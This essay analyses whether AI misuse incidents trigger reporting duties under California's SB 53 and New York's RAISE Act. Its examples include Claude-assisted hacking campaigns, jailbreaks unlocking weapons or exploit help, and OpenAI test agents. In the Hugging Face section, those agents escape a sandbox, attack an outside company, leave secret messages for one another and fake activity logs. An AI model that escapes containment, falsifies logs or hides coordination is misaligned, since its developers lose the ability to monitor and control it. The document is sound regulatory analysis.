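The Mexican theft caused no known injuries, so it could qualify as a catastrophic risk only through "damage to, or loss of, property". The California Legislature defined property as "tangible or intangible property", so the threshold covers more than physical damage and stolen money.

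Copied data is still hard to count as a loss, because the thief usually leaves the original file in place. If the tax authority still had its records after the theft and could keep using them to collect tax, it had not lost them in the ordinary sense.

Copying can still damage something whose value depends on secrecy. According to Thomson Reuters, the attacker targeted private keys for the e.firma, Mexico's electronic signature. Such a key proves that a document came from its owner only while no one else has a copy, so an owner whose key is copied has to replace it. Theft of working signature keys would therefore be a good example of damage to intangible property.

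Names, addresses and tax numbers are a weaker example of damaged property. Privacy law usually protects people's interest in keeping them private, and it is unclear whether the taxpayer or the tax authority would own them. The clearest losses would come later, if criminals used the records to empty bank accounts. Other people's decisions would have contributed to those losses, so they would be hard to trace to a single incident involving Claude.

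The exclusion for falls in share prices gives modest support to a wider reading of "property". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the September analysis of the bill, lists the exclusion among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. If the threshold covered only things that someone destroys or takes away, a fall in a share price would not count, and there would be no need to exclude it. Opponents may have feared that the threshold covered purely financial losses, but drafters also add exclusions just to be safe.

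Even if copied records count, someone has to value them. The 195 million records would have to be worth about $5.13 each to total $1 billion, and criminals would probably pay much less. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an unrelated hacker who took about 26 gigabytes from one victim and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. At the same price per gigabyte, the Mexican data would be worth roughly $9 million to $14 million. The comparison is crude because the value of data depends on what it contains.

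Repairing the harm could cost far more. If warning people, replacing compromised credentials and covering fraud cost $10 per record, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $1.95 billion. Whether the theft passes the threshold may therefore depend on whether the loss is measured by what a thief could earn or by what the victims had to spend. The victims' spending is closer to the idea of damage, though a court might decide that some of it was not damage to property.

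SB 53 does not specify a method of valuation or who should carry it out. The developer has to make the first estimate because it has to decide whether to report. It is badly placed to do this because it does not own the data and may know little about what the hackers took. If the attorney general later sued a large developer for failing to report, a court would have to decide the value.

Nobody has shown that the Mexican theft caused more than $1 billion in damage, so only the broad reading of category 2 could make it reportable. That reading requires a risk of such damage, which does not seem far-fetched, since it would take a loss of a little over $5 per record.

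### Many victims and a single incident

The damage must also arise from "a single incident", and the Mexican attackers broke into at least nine agencies over several weeks. A breakdown by the security company SOCRadar shows how much the break-ins differed. At Monterrey's water utility, the attackers got about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 vendor bid records. At Mexico City's health department, they exploited an email server.

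The more natural reading seems to be that each break-in is a separate incident. Legislators dropped "scheme" and "course of conduct" from the bill, which suggests that break-ins are not one incident merely because one person is behind them. They could still be treated as one incident, because the same people seem to have carried them out as one continuous campaign.

The limit makes little difference for Mexico. Thomson Reuters attributes all 195 million taxpayer records to the tax authority alone, so losses from that break-in would pass $1 billion at the same price of about $5.13 per record. A few thousand procurement records from a water utility add almost nothing. The limit would matter more for GTG-1002, whose operators attacked roughly 30 separate organizations. It would matter less when hackers break into one company and use that access to rob its customers, because all the losses can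 be traced to the first break-in.

Anthropic probably did not have to report the Mexican theft under SB 53, mainly because a person seems to have directed Claude throughout. The data's uncertain value gives the company a second, weaker defense. The hacker's role in the break-in at the tax authority is the fact most likely to change this conclusion. If Claude had carried out that break-in without human oversight, the attack would have been conduct the law lists, and Anthropic would have needed to defend a low estimate of the damage.

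The same reasoning would apply under the RAISE Act, but the act was not yet in force. OpenAI may have faced a similar question, because the attackers used its GPT-4.1 model to analyze the stolen data. If GPT-4.1 is a frontier model, OpenAI could argue that analyzing the data after the theft did not materially contribute to the damage.

### Later campaigns with less human direction

Anthropic's 2026 threat report contains the best candidates for a reportable hacking campaign. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates the report to 10 September. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were unusually notable, so a reportable one should have had a good chance of being included. The hackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found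 no malicious hacking through its Fable or Mythos models.

| Campaign | What ran with little or no human input | What people still did | Examples of reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | Rebuilding malware that security products had detected; scheduled theft from victims' cloud storage | Made individual targeting decisions | More than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over 500,000 companies, all from one agency |
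| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators | Scheduled collection of public documents; research into software flaws | Took a direct part in intrusions | Students' personal data; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Testing and attacking web applications | Set the scope for each target | About 26 gigabytes taken from one victim |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Agents that searched for and checked weaknesses | Chose political parties, media and related organizations as targets | Internal access to at least 14 organizations; about 140,000 records that included political opinions |
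| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one theft | Set general goals and sought payment | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider |

Some of the most automated activity was not an attack. GTG-10007 had thirteen AI agents collecting documents on a schedule without human involvement, but the documents were publicly accessible. GTG-20006's scheduled jobs did take private data, but a scheduled job can be an ordinary script. If Claude only wrote the script, it is doubtful that the model was "engaging in" the attack when the script ran later.

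GTG-50020 comes closer to the wording of the law. Anthropic reports that its agents tested web applications for weaknesses "without human supervision", and that the system could then exploit what it found. The operator still set the scope for each target, but that might not be enough supervision under the test of whether a person understood the harmful step and could have stopped it. The known losses are far below $1 billion. In a later campaign, the same hacker attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to one.

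The theft from the software provider is the strongest case. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters broke into the provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the cloud accounts of over 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of the work.

The wider pattern in this group also weakens the argument that people supervised the attacks. According to Anthropic, an operator would often give Claude a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and let it study the network, write and run scripts, and repeat until it had finished. Very often the operator may not have understood the network under attack. A person who does not understand what the model is about to do can hardly oversee it meaningfully, even if he can switch it off. But Anthropic also notes that people across these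 campaigns remained heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them.

The single-incident requirement is also easier to meet than in the Mexico case, because one break-in at the provider exposed all the customers. But evidence of the scale of the damage is missing. Anthropic gives no dollar figure, and losses would have to average more than $5 million per customer for the total to pass $1 billion. That would be a lot for copied data alone, though not impossible if the stolen tokens led to further thefts.

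If the theft took place after SB 53 came into force, Anthropic probably did not have to report it under the strict reading. Under the broad reading, the case is close, because Anthropic would have to consider how much damage the hackers could foreseeably have done with access to so many businesses. If this one break-in were proven to have caused more than $1 billion in property damage, a report would be hard to avoid under either reading. The answer under the RAISE Act is again hypothetical.

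In another ShinyHunters break-in, at an energy company, the hackers claimed they could remotely control the charging current of electric-vehicle chargers in customers' homes. If the claim is true, a model acting alone might have put many people in danger, and the casualty threshold could apply without any argument over what the data was worth. However, Anthropic reports no injuries.

A hacking campaign can cause large losses even under close human supervision. Anthropic found that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. If a hacker used a jailbroken Claude to do $5 billion in damage but directed it closely throughout, the developer would probably have nothing to report under category 2.

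## A jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons

"Expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon is listed conduct even if a person makes every decision, which is not true of a cyberattack, so this misuse fits category 2 more easily than hacking does. The developer still has nothing to report until harm occurs, which may be at the end of a long plot.

The table below follows a hypothetical plot through four stages. The strict reading of category 2 requires the full catastrophe, while the broad reading requires only some harm from a risk of that size. Both columns assume the help came from a frontier model and that no exclusion applies.

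| Stage | Report due on the strict reading? | Report due on the broad reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A tester finds a broad jailbreak | No | No |
| A malicious user gets real help | No | No |
| The police catch the user before release | No | Only if making the weapon has already done some harm |
| The weapon hurts people | Only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50, or does over $1 billion in property damage | Yes, if the attack could foreseeably have passed either threshold |

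### What testers have found

Developers and governments pay people to attack safeguards before criminals do. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. A narrow jailbreak might unlock one answer, which is unlikely to help anyone much with a weapon that takes many steps to make.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But it also reported that the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse had risen fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

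Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, gave similar figures that month in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). He said the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Unlocking help with biological misuse took about five hours, while unlocking other harmful content took ten minutes. The institute attributed such differences mainly to how much effort a company had put into its defenses, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Specialists did this work, so the times give little indication of how long an ordinary criminal would need.

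Results from 2026 vary more between models. In July the research group FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were both jailbroken. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the four models. But many criminal groups could afford $14,000, so the result doesn't show that the two stronger models are safe from a determined attacker.

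Fable 5 also went through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that over 1,000 hours of outside work turned up no universal jailbreak. However, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 feature in News Times, reports that the British institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested and had got models to share instructions for chemical and biological weapons. Some of those findings may date from 2025 or earlier.

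The institute works with developers to fix the weaknesses it finds. Category 2 does not require the developer to report them to a state office as well, because a tester who asks about weapons is not building a weapon and nobody is hurt.

A tester's finding can still affect the developer's other duties. Both laws prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that advertised that no one had broken its safeguards against weapons help, while it knew of a universal jailbreak, would probably violate that rule.

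Public disclosure can also depend on when a jailbreak is found. A universal jailbreak found before release might be disclosed in the risk summary that a large developer publishes with a new model. This summary may be part of a system card, the technical document that companies usually publish at launch. A jailbreak found a week after release triggers no new transparency report unless the developer substantially modifies the model.

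### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

A safeguard bypass led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, but it involved hacking rather than weapons. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

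After learning of the researchers' report, the federal government applied export controls to both models on 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

AI Central's *Grounded*, a newsletter account of the episode, notes that the order gave no specifics about the risk to national security. Most of what is publicly known about the bypass therefore comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it as minor. The company says the bypass unlocked routine defensive security work that its classifiers had blocked only as a precaution. Every other model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code.

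Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The company opened a program for outside researchers to submit further cyber jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for submissions around the clock.

SB 53 did not require Anthropic to report the bypass on either reading of category 2, because researchers were directing the model and no harm is known to have followed. The same would be true if they had unlocked help with weapons instead. The federal government nonetheless took a leading model out of service over the bypass.

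Even a reporting duty might not have given California much warning, because the federal order came three days after launch and SB 53 allows 15 days to report.

### Real help for a malicious user

If a user who intends to kill people uses a jailbreak to get working advice on a weapon, the model may be engaging in conduct listed in the laws. Whether it is depends partly on what counts as "expert-level assistance", which neither law defines.

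"Expert-level" could refer to the quality of the help or to its effect on the person who receives it. Quality seems the better reading, because the term describes the assistance. A beginner taught by a chess grandmaster gets expert-level help even if he doesn't improve.

Current models may well meet that standard in some kinds of laboratory work. By late 2025, the AI Security Institute had found models up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Skill with laboratory experiments is only indirect evidence of skill with weapons, and a model can give a confident but wrong answer. A specialist would have to read the conversation to judge it.

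The developer is most likely to have a record of that conversation. It can also compare the answers with its own tests of what information the model can provide. Government weapons scientists could probably judge the answers better, but they would need the developer or the police to share them. Neither law appears to require a developer to keep its users' conversations. SB 53 has a five-year retention rule, which the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act repeats, but it covers only what a developer redacts from its published documents.

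Even expert-level help may fall under the exclusion for information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". The exclusion was a late addition to SB 53, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. It presumably exists so that developers are not responsible for facts anyone could look up.

Much depends on how similar the form has to be. Fifty cookbooks might together contain everything known about bread. A baker who looks at a failed loaf and explains what went wrong may add no new fact, but the person who baked it could have read all fifty books without finding the answer. A model that gathers scattered facts and applies them to one user's mistakes gives much the same kind of help.

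A regulator could argue that the exclusion does not apply if no public source had combined the facts in the model's answer, even if each fact was already in print. This seems stronger than a developer's argument that the exclusion applies whenever each fact was in print. Models learn much of their information from public text, so the developer's reading would exclude almost all of their output.

The public source must also be something "other than a foundation model", so Anthropic's point about Fable 5, that weaker models could do the same work, would not satisfy this exclusion. That point might still help a developer argue that its model did not materially contribute to an attack.

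Anthropic's own severity measure is more lenient on this point. Its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks scores "capability gain" by how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw before anyone else knew of it would be serious, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner now detects it.

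The legal exclusion raises the same timing problem, because neither law specifies whether the information must be public when the model gives it or when the developer decides whether to report. The first reading is more natural, since later publication cannot change what the user gained from the model's help. Under the second, an attacker could make the incident unreportable by posting the information online afterward.

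To apply the exclusion, someone has to compare the conversation with the published literature. The developer makes the first comparison, and it has a reason to find a match. A written list of the public sources that match a weapons answer would help the next attacker, so the developer would have to guard its analysis.

The developer does not need to settle these questions yet. Nobody has been harmed, so no report is due on either reading.

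### A plot that ends in an arrest

If the police then find the user with a finished weapon, most people would expect the developer to have to tell the state. Some of those who worked on SB 53 seem to have expected this too. A press release on a California State Senate website gives "model-enabled CBRN threats" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) as an example of a reportable incident, and a threat can exist long before anyone gets hurt. The Assembly committee's example of a model that "helped develop a bioweapon" suggests the same expectation, but neither document changes the text of the statute, which includes the word "harm".

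The definition of catastrophic risk counts only deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so such a weapon probably does not qualify if it is never used, although making it is arguably harmful in itself.

On the broad reading, the developer's duty to report may then depend on whether the user had a small accident. If he burned his hands while making the weapon, or contaminated a rented apartment, harm has occurred, and the developer would have to report it if the weapon could foreseeably have caused a catastrophe. If he worked carefully and damaged nothing, the developer would have no such duty. This is a poor way to sort cases, because a careful weapon-maker is probably more dangerous than a careless one.

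The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger applies only to an event that already qualifies as a critical safety incident, so it does not solve the problem. A developer that discovers a plot can still call the police, even if state law does not require it.

### After the weapon hurts people

Suppose instead that nobody stops the user, and the weapon kills or seriously injures 80 people. Both readings then require a report, provided that the model's help meets the definition. If the weapon injures 20 people, only the broad reading requires a report.

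The definition also requires that the developer's model "materially contribute" to the deaths or injuries. This could mean that the attack would have failed without the model, or only that the model made a real difference. The second meaning is closer to ordinary usage, since a getaway driver contributes materially to a robbery even if the robbers could have escaped without one. But an attacker who got one minor answer from a model and everything else from a trained accomplice would be a doubtful case under either meaning.

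No single organization is likely to have all the evidence. The developer has whatever conversations it kept. The police may have the attacker's computer, notes and equipment, and hospitals know how many people he injured. Scientists could compare the weapon with the model's advice, and an unusual mistake in both would be strong evidence that the attacker had relied on that advice.

This would be harder if an attacker used models from three companies, because each company would see only part of the plan. A developer might also not know that one of its users was responsible until investigators contacted it. Members of the public can file reports too, but few would know what the model had contributed.

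Because of the public-information exclusion, an attack that killed 60 people would not count as an incident under category 2 if the model had only repeated information from a textbook. A developer that relied on this exclusion would be taking a large legal risk on its own judgment of what was already public.

### Whether to require reports of testers' findings

No report is due until someone is harmed, so a state office may first learn of a jailbreak from the police or the news. Requiring developers to report what testers find would give it much earlier notice. One objection is that jailbreaks are routine. Anthropic expects people to find many minor ones and thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust.

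People also disagree about which claimed jailbreaks are real. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A small state office could spend much of its time on such disputes.

A report could also spread a bypass that still works. Until the developer fixes the problem, anyone who reads a description of the technique might leak it. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the public records law for a similar reason. In section 6 of SB 53, it found that they may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed.

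The Fable 5 episode gives developers another reason to resist. Anthropic lost the worldwide use of its newest models for about 18 days over a finding it considered minor. A company that expects such a response may search less thoroughly for jailbreaks, or discourage outsiders from searching.

The main reply is that a tester's finding is the earliest warning, since it can come before any criminal has received help and while the developer still has time to fix the safeguard. A universal jailbreak for weapons help is also a good example of the "emerging risks" that SB 53's findings mention. Ziosi and colleagues likewise argue in their Carnegie study that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

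The risk that a report will leak is mostly a reason to limit what it contains. A developer could tell the state that someone had defeated its safeguards against biological weapons questions, how reliably the bypass worked and whether it had fixed the problem, without describing the technique. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident, which a report like this could satisfy.

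Anthropic seems to accept that some notices of this kind can be safe. After the suspension, it promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. But the promise is voluntary and appears among its commitments to the federal government, so it may not cover California or New York. Anthropic also decides which jailbreaks are significant. Its severity scale could make that decision more consistent, but it is a draft and covers only cyber jailbreaks.

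The objection about the number of reports is strong for minor jailbreaks but much weaker for universal ones that unlock help with weapons. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so a duty to report only those would have produced no reports about that model by then. It would probably produce more reports about models that are easier to jailbreak, which regulators have the most reason to ask about.

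## When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Although no outside user had jailbroken the agents, the break-in was the first public test of what counts as a critical safety incident. It also raised questions about categories 3 and 4, which hardly matter in the hacking and weapons cases.

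### What the agents did and when OpenAI knew

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to have no internet access.

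The agents used a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox to reach the internet. They worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Nobody had told the agents to leave the sandbox or attack another company. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI later described their actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

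The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down, then disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behavior, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, so their report does not establish what the company knew before the attack.

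Arnold and Llerena, in their commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, say the attack caused limited monetary harm and no physical injury. When KQED wrote about it in July, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

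### Why categories 1 to 3 do not fit

Arnold and Llerena conclude that categories 1 to 3 do not apply because the attack did not cause the harm those categories require. Nobody was injured, which rules out category 1.

The break-in met more of category 2's criteria than most of the hacking campaigns run through Claude did. A model carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight, and also evaded its developer's control. Either act is conduct listed in category 2. But the damage was far below $1 billion, so the strict reading of category 2 excludes the break-in. The broad reading would require a report only if the attack could foreseeably have caused damage on that scale, which is hard to judge without knowing what else the agents could have reached inside Hugging Face.

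Category 3 depends on "loss of control", which neither law defines. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel describes it as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. OpenAI's agents seem to fit that description, since Hugging Face had to stop them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also called the episode a loss of control.

The attack met every requirement of category 3 except injury. Under the July 2025 version of SB 53, property damage would have been enough, and Hugging Face's repair costs might have qualified. The amendment that removed property damage may have kept this attack out of the category.

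### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Category 4 requires no injury. It applies when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met all the conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The agents may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Escaping a sandbox through a flaw is not necessarily deceptive.

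Stronger evidence came out in late August, after Arnold and Llerena published their analysis. Mission Local reports that METR found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Hiding messages is arguably only concealment, but faking a log entry is much closer to lying. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, the false entries were probably deceptive techniques against the company.

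OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system, not its staff. That defense would be weak if the scoring system and the staff relied on the same logs. Whether the agents meant to deceive anyone is a harder question, and Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is difficult to define if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. A more practical test would be whether the agents created a false record that could mislead the people monitoring them.

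### Whether the test was exempt

Deception does not count under category 4 if it happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and their reading is closer to the text. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking within a controlled environment but, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

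Suppose a bank pays a locksmith to open a practice safe, and he breaks through the wall and opens a safe in the shop next door. The bank meant to test his skill with safes, but it did not design the test to produce a burglary.

In the exemption, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI could argue that the phrase covers any attempt to get past security, since it had asked the models to hack. But if every hacking test were exempt, developers could leave out the incidents most likely to reveal that a model had escaped their control. The exemption applies only to category 4, so an injury during a test could still be reportable under another category.

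### Whether the attack showed a greater risk of catastrophe

The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to satisfy, because stealing test answers is a long way from killing people or causing enormous property damage. Autonomous hacking skills do make the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in a model's abilities.

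The law does not specify what the risk must have increased from. It could mean that the event itself made a catastrophe more likely, or that the event revealed a greater risk than the developer had recognized. The word "demonstrates" favors the second meaning. A failed brake test, for example, demonstrates that a car is more dangerous than its owner thought, even though the test did not add to the danger.

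On that reading, there is a reasonable case for reporting the break-in. OpenAI relied on a sandbox to contain its models, but they escaped, attacked an outside company and falsified records. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that found a shared message board joined the attack. These facts show more than a general improvement in hacking ability, but they do not show how much closer the models came to causing a catastrophe. "Materially" must also exclude some worrying events.

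Category 4 was therefore a closer call by the end of August than it had seemed in July. OpenAI could defend not reporting, though it could also have defended filing a report. Under the July 2025 bill, which did not require increased catastrophic risk, the faked logs would probably have been enough.

Arnold and Llerena also see a circular problem. A developer may need a full investigation to find out whether a model deceived it or showed an increased risk, yet incident reporting is meant to produce that kind of information.

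### What officials and OpenAI said

On 10 August, before METR published its findings about the faked logs, Cal OES deputy director Jonathan Snow told legislators that the break-in fell below the threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but neither of them said which part of category 4 the attack failed to meet. The agency has not said publicly whether METR's findings changed its assessment.

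State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong but there was more work to do. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, would have covered the incident, but he did not claim the same for SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the reporting thresholds when SB 53 passed. Lawmakers seem to have set those thresholds above anything that had happened by then.

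OpenAI asked for a stronger law but does not seem to have taken a public position on category 4. It disclosed the attack voluntarily and notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This shows that a company can tell one regulator about an event that another considers below its reporting threshold, though it does not prove that the European rules required a notice.

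### Ordinary jailbreaks under categories 3 and 4

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user deceives the model, so category 4 does not apply, even if the developer's classifiers fail to notice a dangerous answer. A jailbroken model does deceive the victim if it follows a hacker's instruction to delete traces of an intrusion from the victim's computers, but category 4 covers only deception of the developer.

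Category 3, loss of control, is also a poor fit. The developer of a jailbroken model can often still ban the account or block further requests, so the UN panel's description of loss of control would not cover this case.

The answer changes if the user also loses control of the model. In the earlier chemical plant example, a jailbroken model released a toxic cloud that burned three workers. Suppose the criminal had tried to call off the attack but the model had continued. Category 3 would then apply if the continued attack caused the burns, and an injury to one worker would be enough. The developer would no longer have to choose between the strict and broad readings of category 2.

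### Whether a jailbroken model is evading control

The listed conduct includes "evading the control of its frontier developer or user," and the "or" suggests that evading either one is enough. A regulator could therefore argue that a jailbroken model evades its developer's control even while it obeys the user. This argument is weak for an ordinary jailbreak because the user gets around the controls and the model only follows instructions, as the hackers and Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

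OpenAI's agents are a much clearer example of evasion. OpenAI had put them in a sandbox, and they left it without anyone asking them to. A jailbroken model comes closer to this if it actively tries to get around its developer's monitoring, for example by disguising what it is doing.

This could matter for hacking campaigns in which a person directs the model. Human oversight usually keeps such attacks out of category 2, but it is irrelevant to whether the model evaded control. If the model also hid its work from the developer, a regulator could rely on that evasion without proving that the attack was unsupervised. Category 2 would still require harm and a risk on the catastrophic scale.

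### A model that hides its work at a user's request

The same behavior could also fall under category 4, and then the developer might have to report it even if nobody was hurt. In the earlier example, a pupil gets a mathematics tutor to reveal an answer. If the pupil also persuades the tutor to write "gave a hint only" in a log that its developer checks, the tutor has told a lie, even though the pupil thought of it.

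Both laws require only that the model "use" deceptive techniques against its developer. The deception does not have to originate with the model, just as a person who lies on someone else's instructions is still lying. The drafters could have excluded conduct that a human directs, as they did for cyberattacks, but they put no similar limit in category 4.

There is a reasonable argument for a narrower reading. The exception for evaluations suggests that the drafters were thinking of models that deceive on their own initiative, since developers test for that behavior. The deception must also be intended "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and a model that follows a user's request may have no such purpose of its own. But a strict test of purpose would be hard to meet even in the case of OpenAI's agents, which may have been pursuing only a better score, and nobody can reliably prove a model's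 intentions.

The better reading of the text seems to include deception that a user requests, though no official or court appears to have considered the question. That reading is somewhat stronger in California because SB 53 includes an instruction to construe it liberally. In New York, the office that receives the reports could try to settle the question by rule.

Even on this reading, most such cases would not be reportable, because the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the pupil's false log entry does not. A stronger case would be a user who gets expert-level help with a biological weapon and has the model disguise the conversation from the developer's monitoring. Refusal training would already have failed, and the disguise would weaken a safeguard that might have caught the user afterwards, as monitoring eventually exposed the hackers in the GTG-1002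 spying campaign.

If the disguise worked reliably, it would probably show that the risk was materially greater than the developer had believed. The developer could then have to report the event under category 4, though not under category 2, because the weapon had not hurt anyone. The statutory test is what the deception demonstrated. Banning the user and fixing the weakness would not change that, though the developer might argue that these steps had brought the risk back down. If a tester produced the same result in an exercise designed to look for it, the exception for evaluations would apply.

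| Event | Target of the deception | Reportable under category 4? |
|---|---|---|
| A user tricks a model into giving a forbidden answer | The model | No |
| A jailbroken model hides a hacker's intrusion from the victim | The victim | No |
| A jailbroken model falsifies a log of homework answers | The developer | No, because it shows no increased catastrophic risk |
| A jailbroken model hides expert-level weapons help from monitoring | The developer | Possibly, even without an injury |
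| OpenAI's agents fake their activity logs during a hacking test | Probably the developer | Doubtful, mainly because of the risk condition |

### Proposals to change SB 53

OpenAI published its proposed monitoring amendment on 21 August. OpenAI defined the "serious incidents" that developers should look for as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget reported that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

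The public request was about monitoring, not the definition of a critical safety incident. A developer could monitor its models closely, discover another break-in and still have no duty to report it. The proposal would also not cover misuse of released models.

OpenAI's definition of a serious incident would be much more useful for reporting misuse if California applied it to released models and required reporting. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, $1 billion threshold or requirement that the model act without supervision. The theft of Mexican government records would probably meet it. Help with a weapon would not meet it unless it also involved breaking into someone's systems.

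The Next Web reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, welcomed OpenAI's acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before release. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who worried that the monitoring costs could protect large developers from smaller rivals but thought such protections might be necessary.

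The request came late in the year. California's legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, and no change to the incident definition appears to have passed. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in early September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree to an industry-wide safety pact. Such a pact would not change those states' laws.

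Governor Newsom then ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He also convened experts to advise on changes to the law. Their recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing from training through deployment, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The experts also proposed cutting the ordinary reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

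These recommendations could cover misuse by users, because they apply to models after release. But the governor's announcement does not specify which additional incidents developers would have to report. It presents the proposals as a response to models that escaped testing environments and to the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The report deals only with catastrophic risk, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, so an expanded definition might include a jailbreak that got a model to help with weapons but exclude most other jailbreaks.

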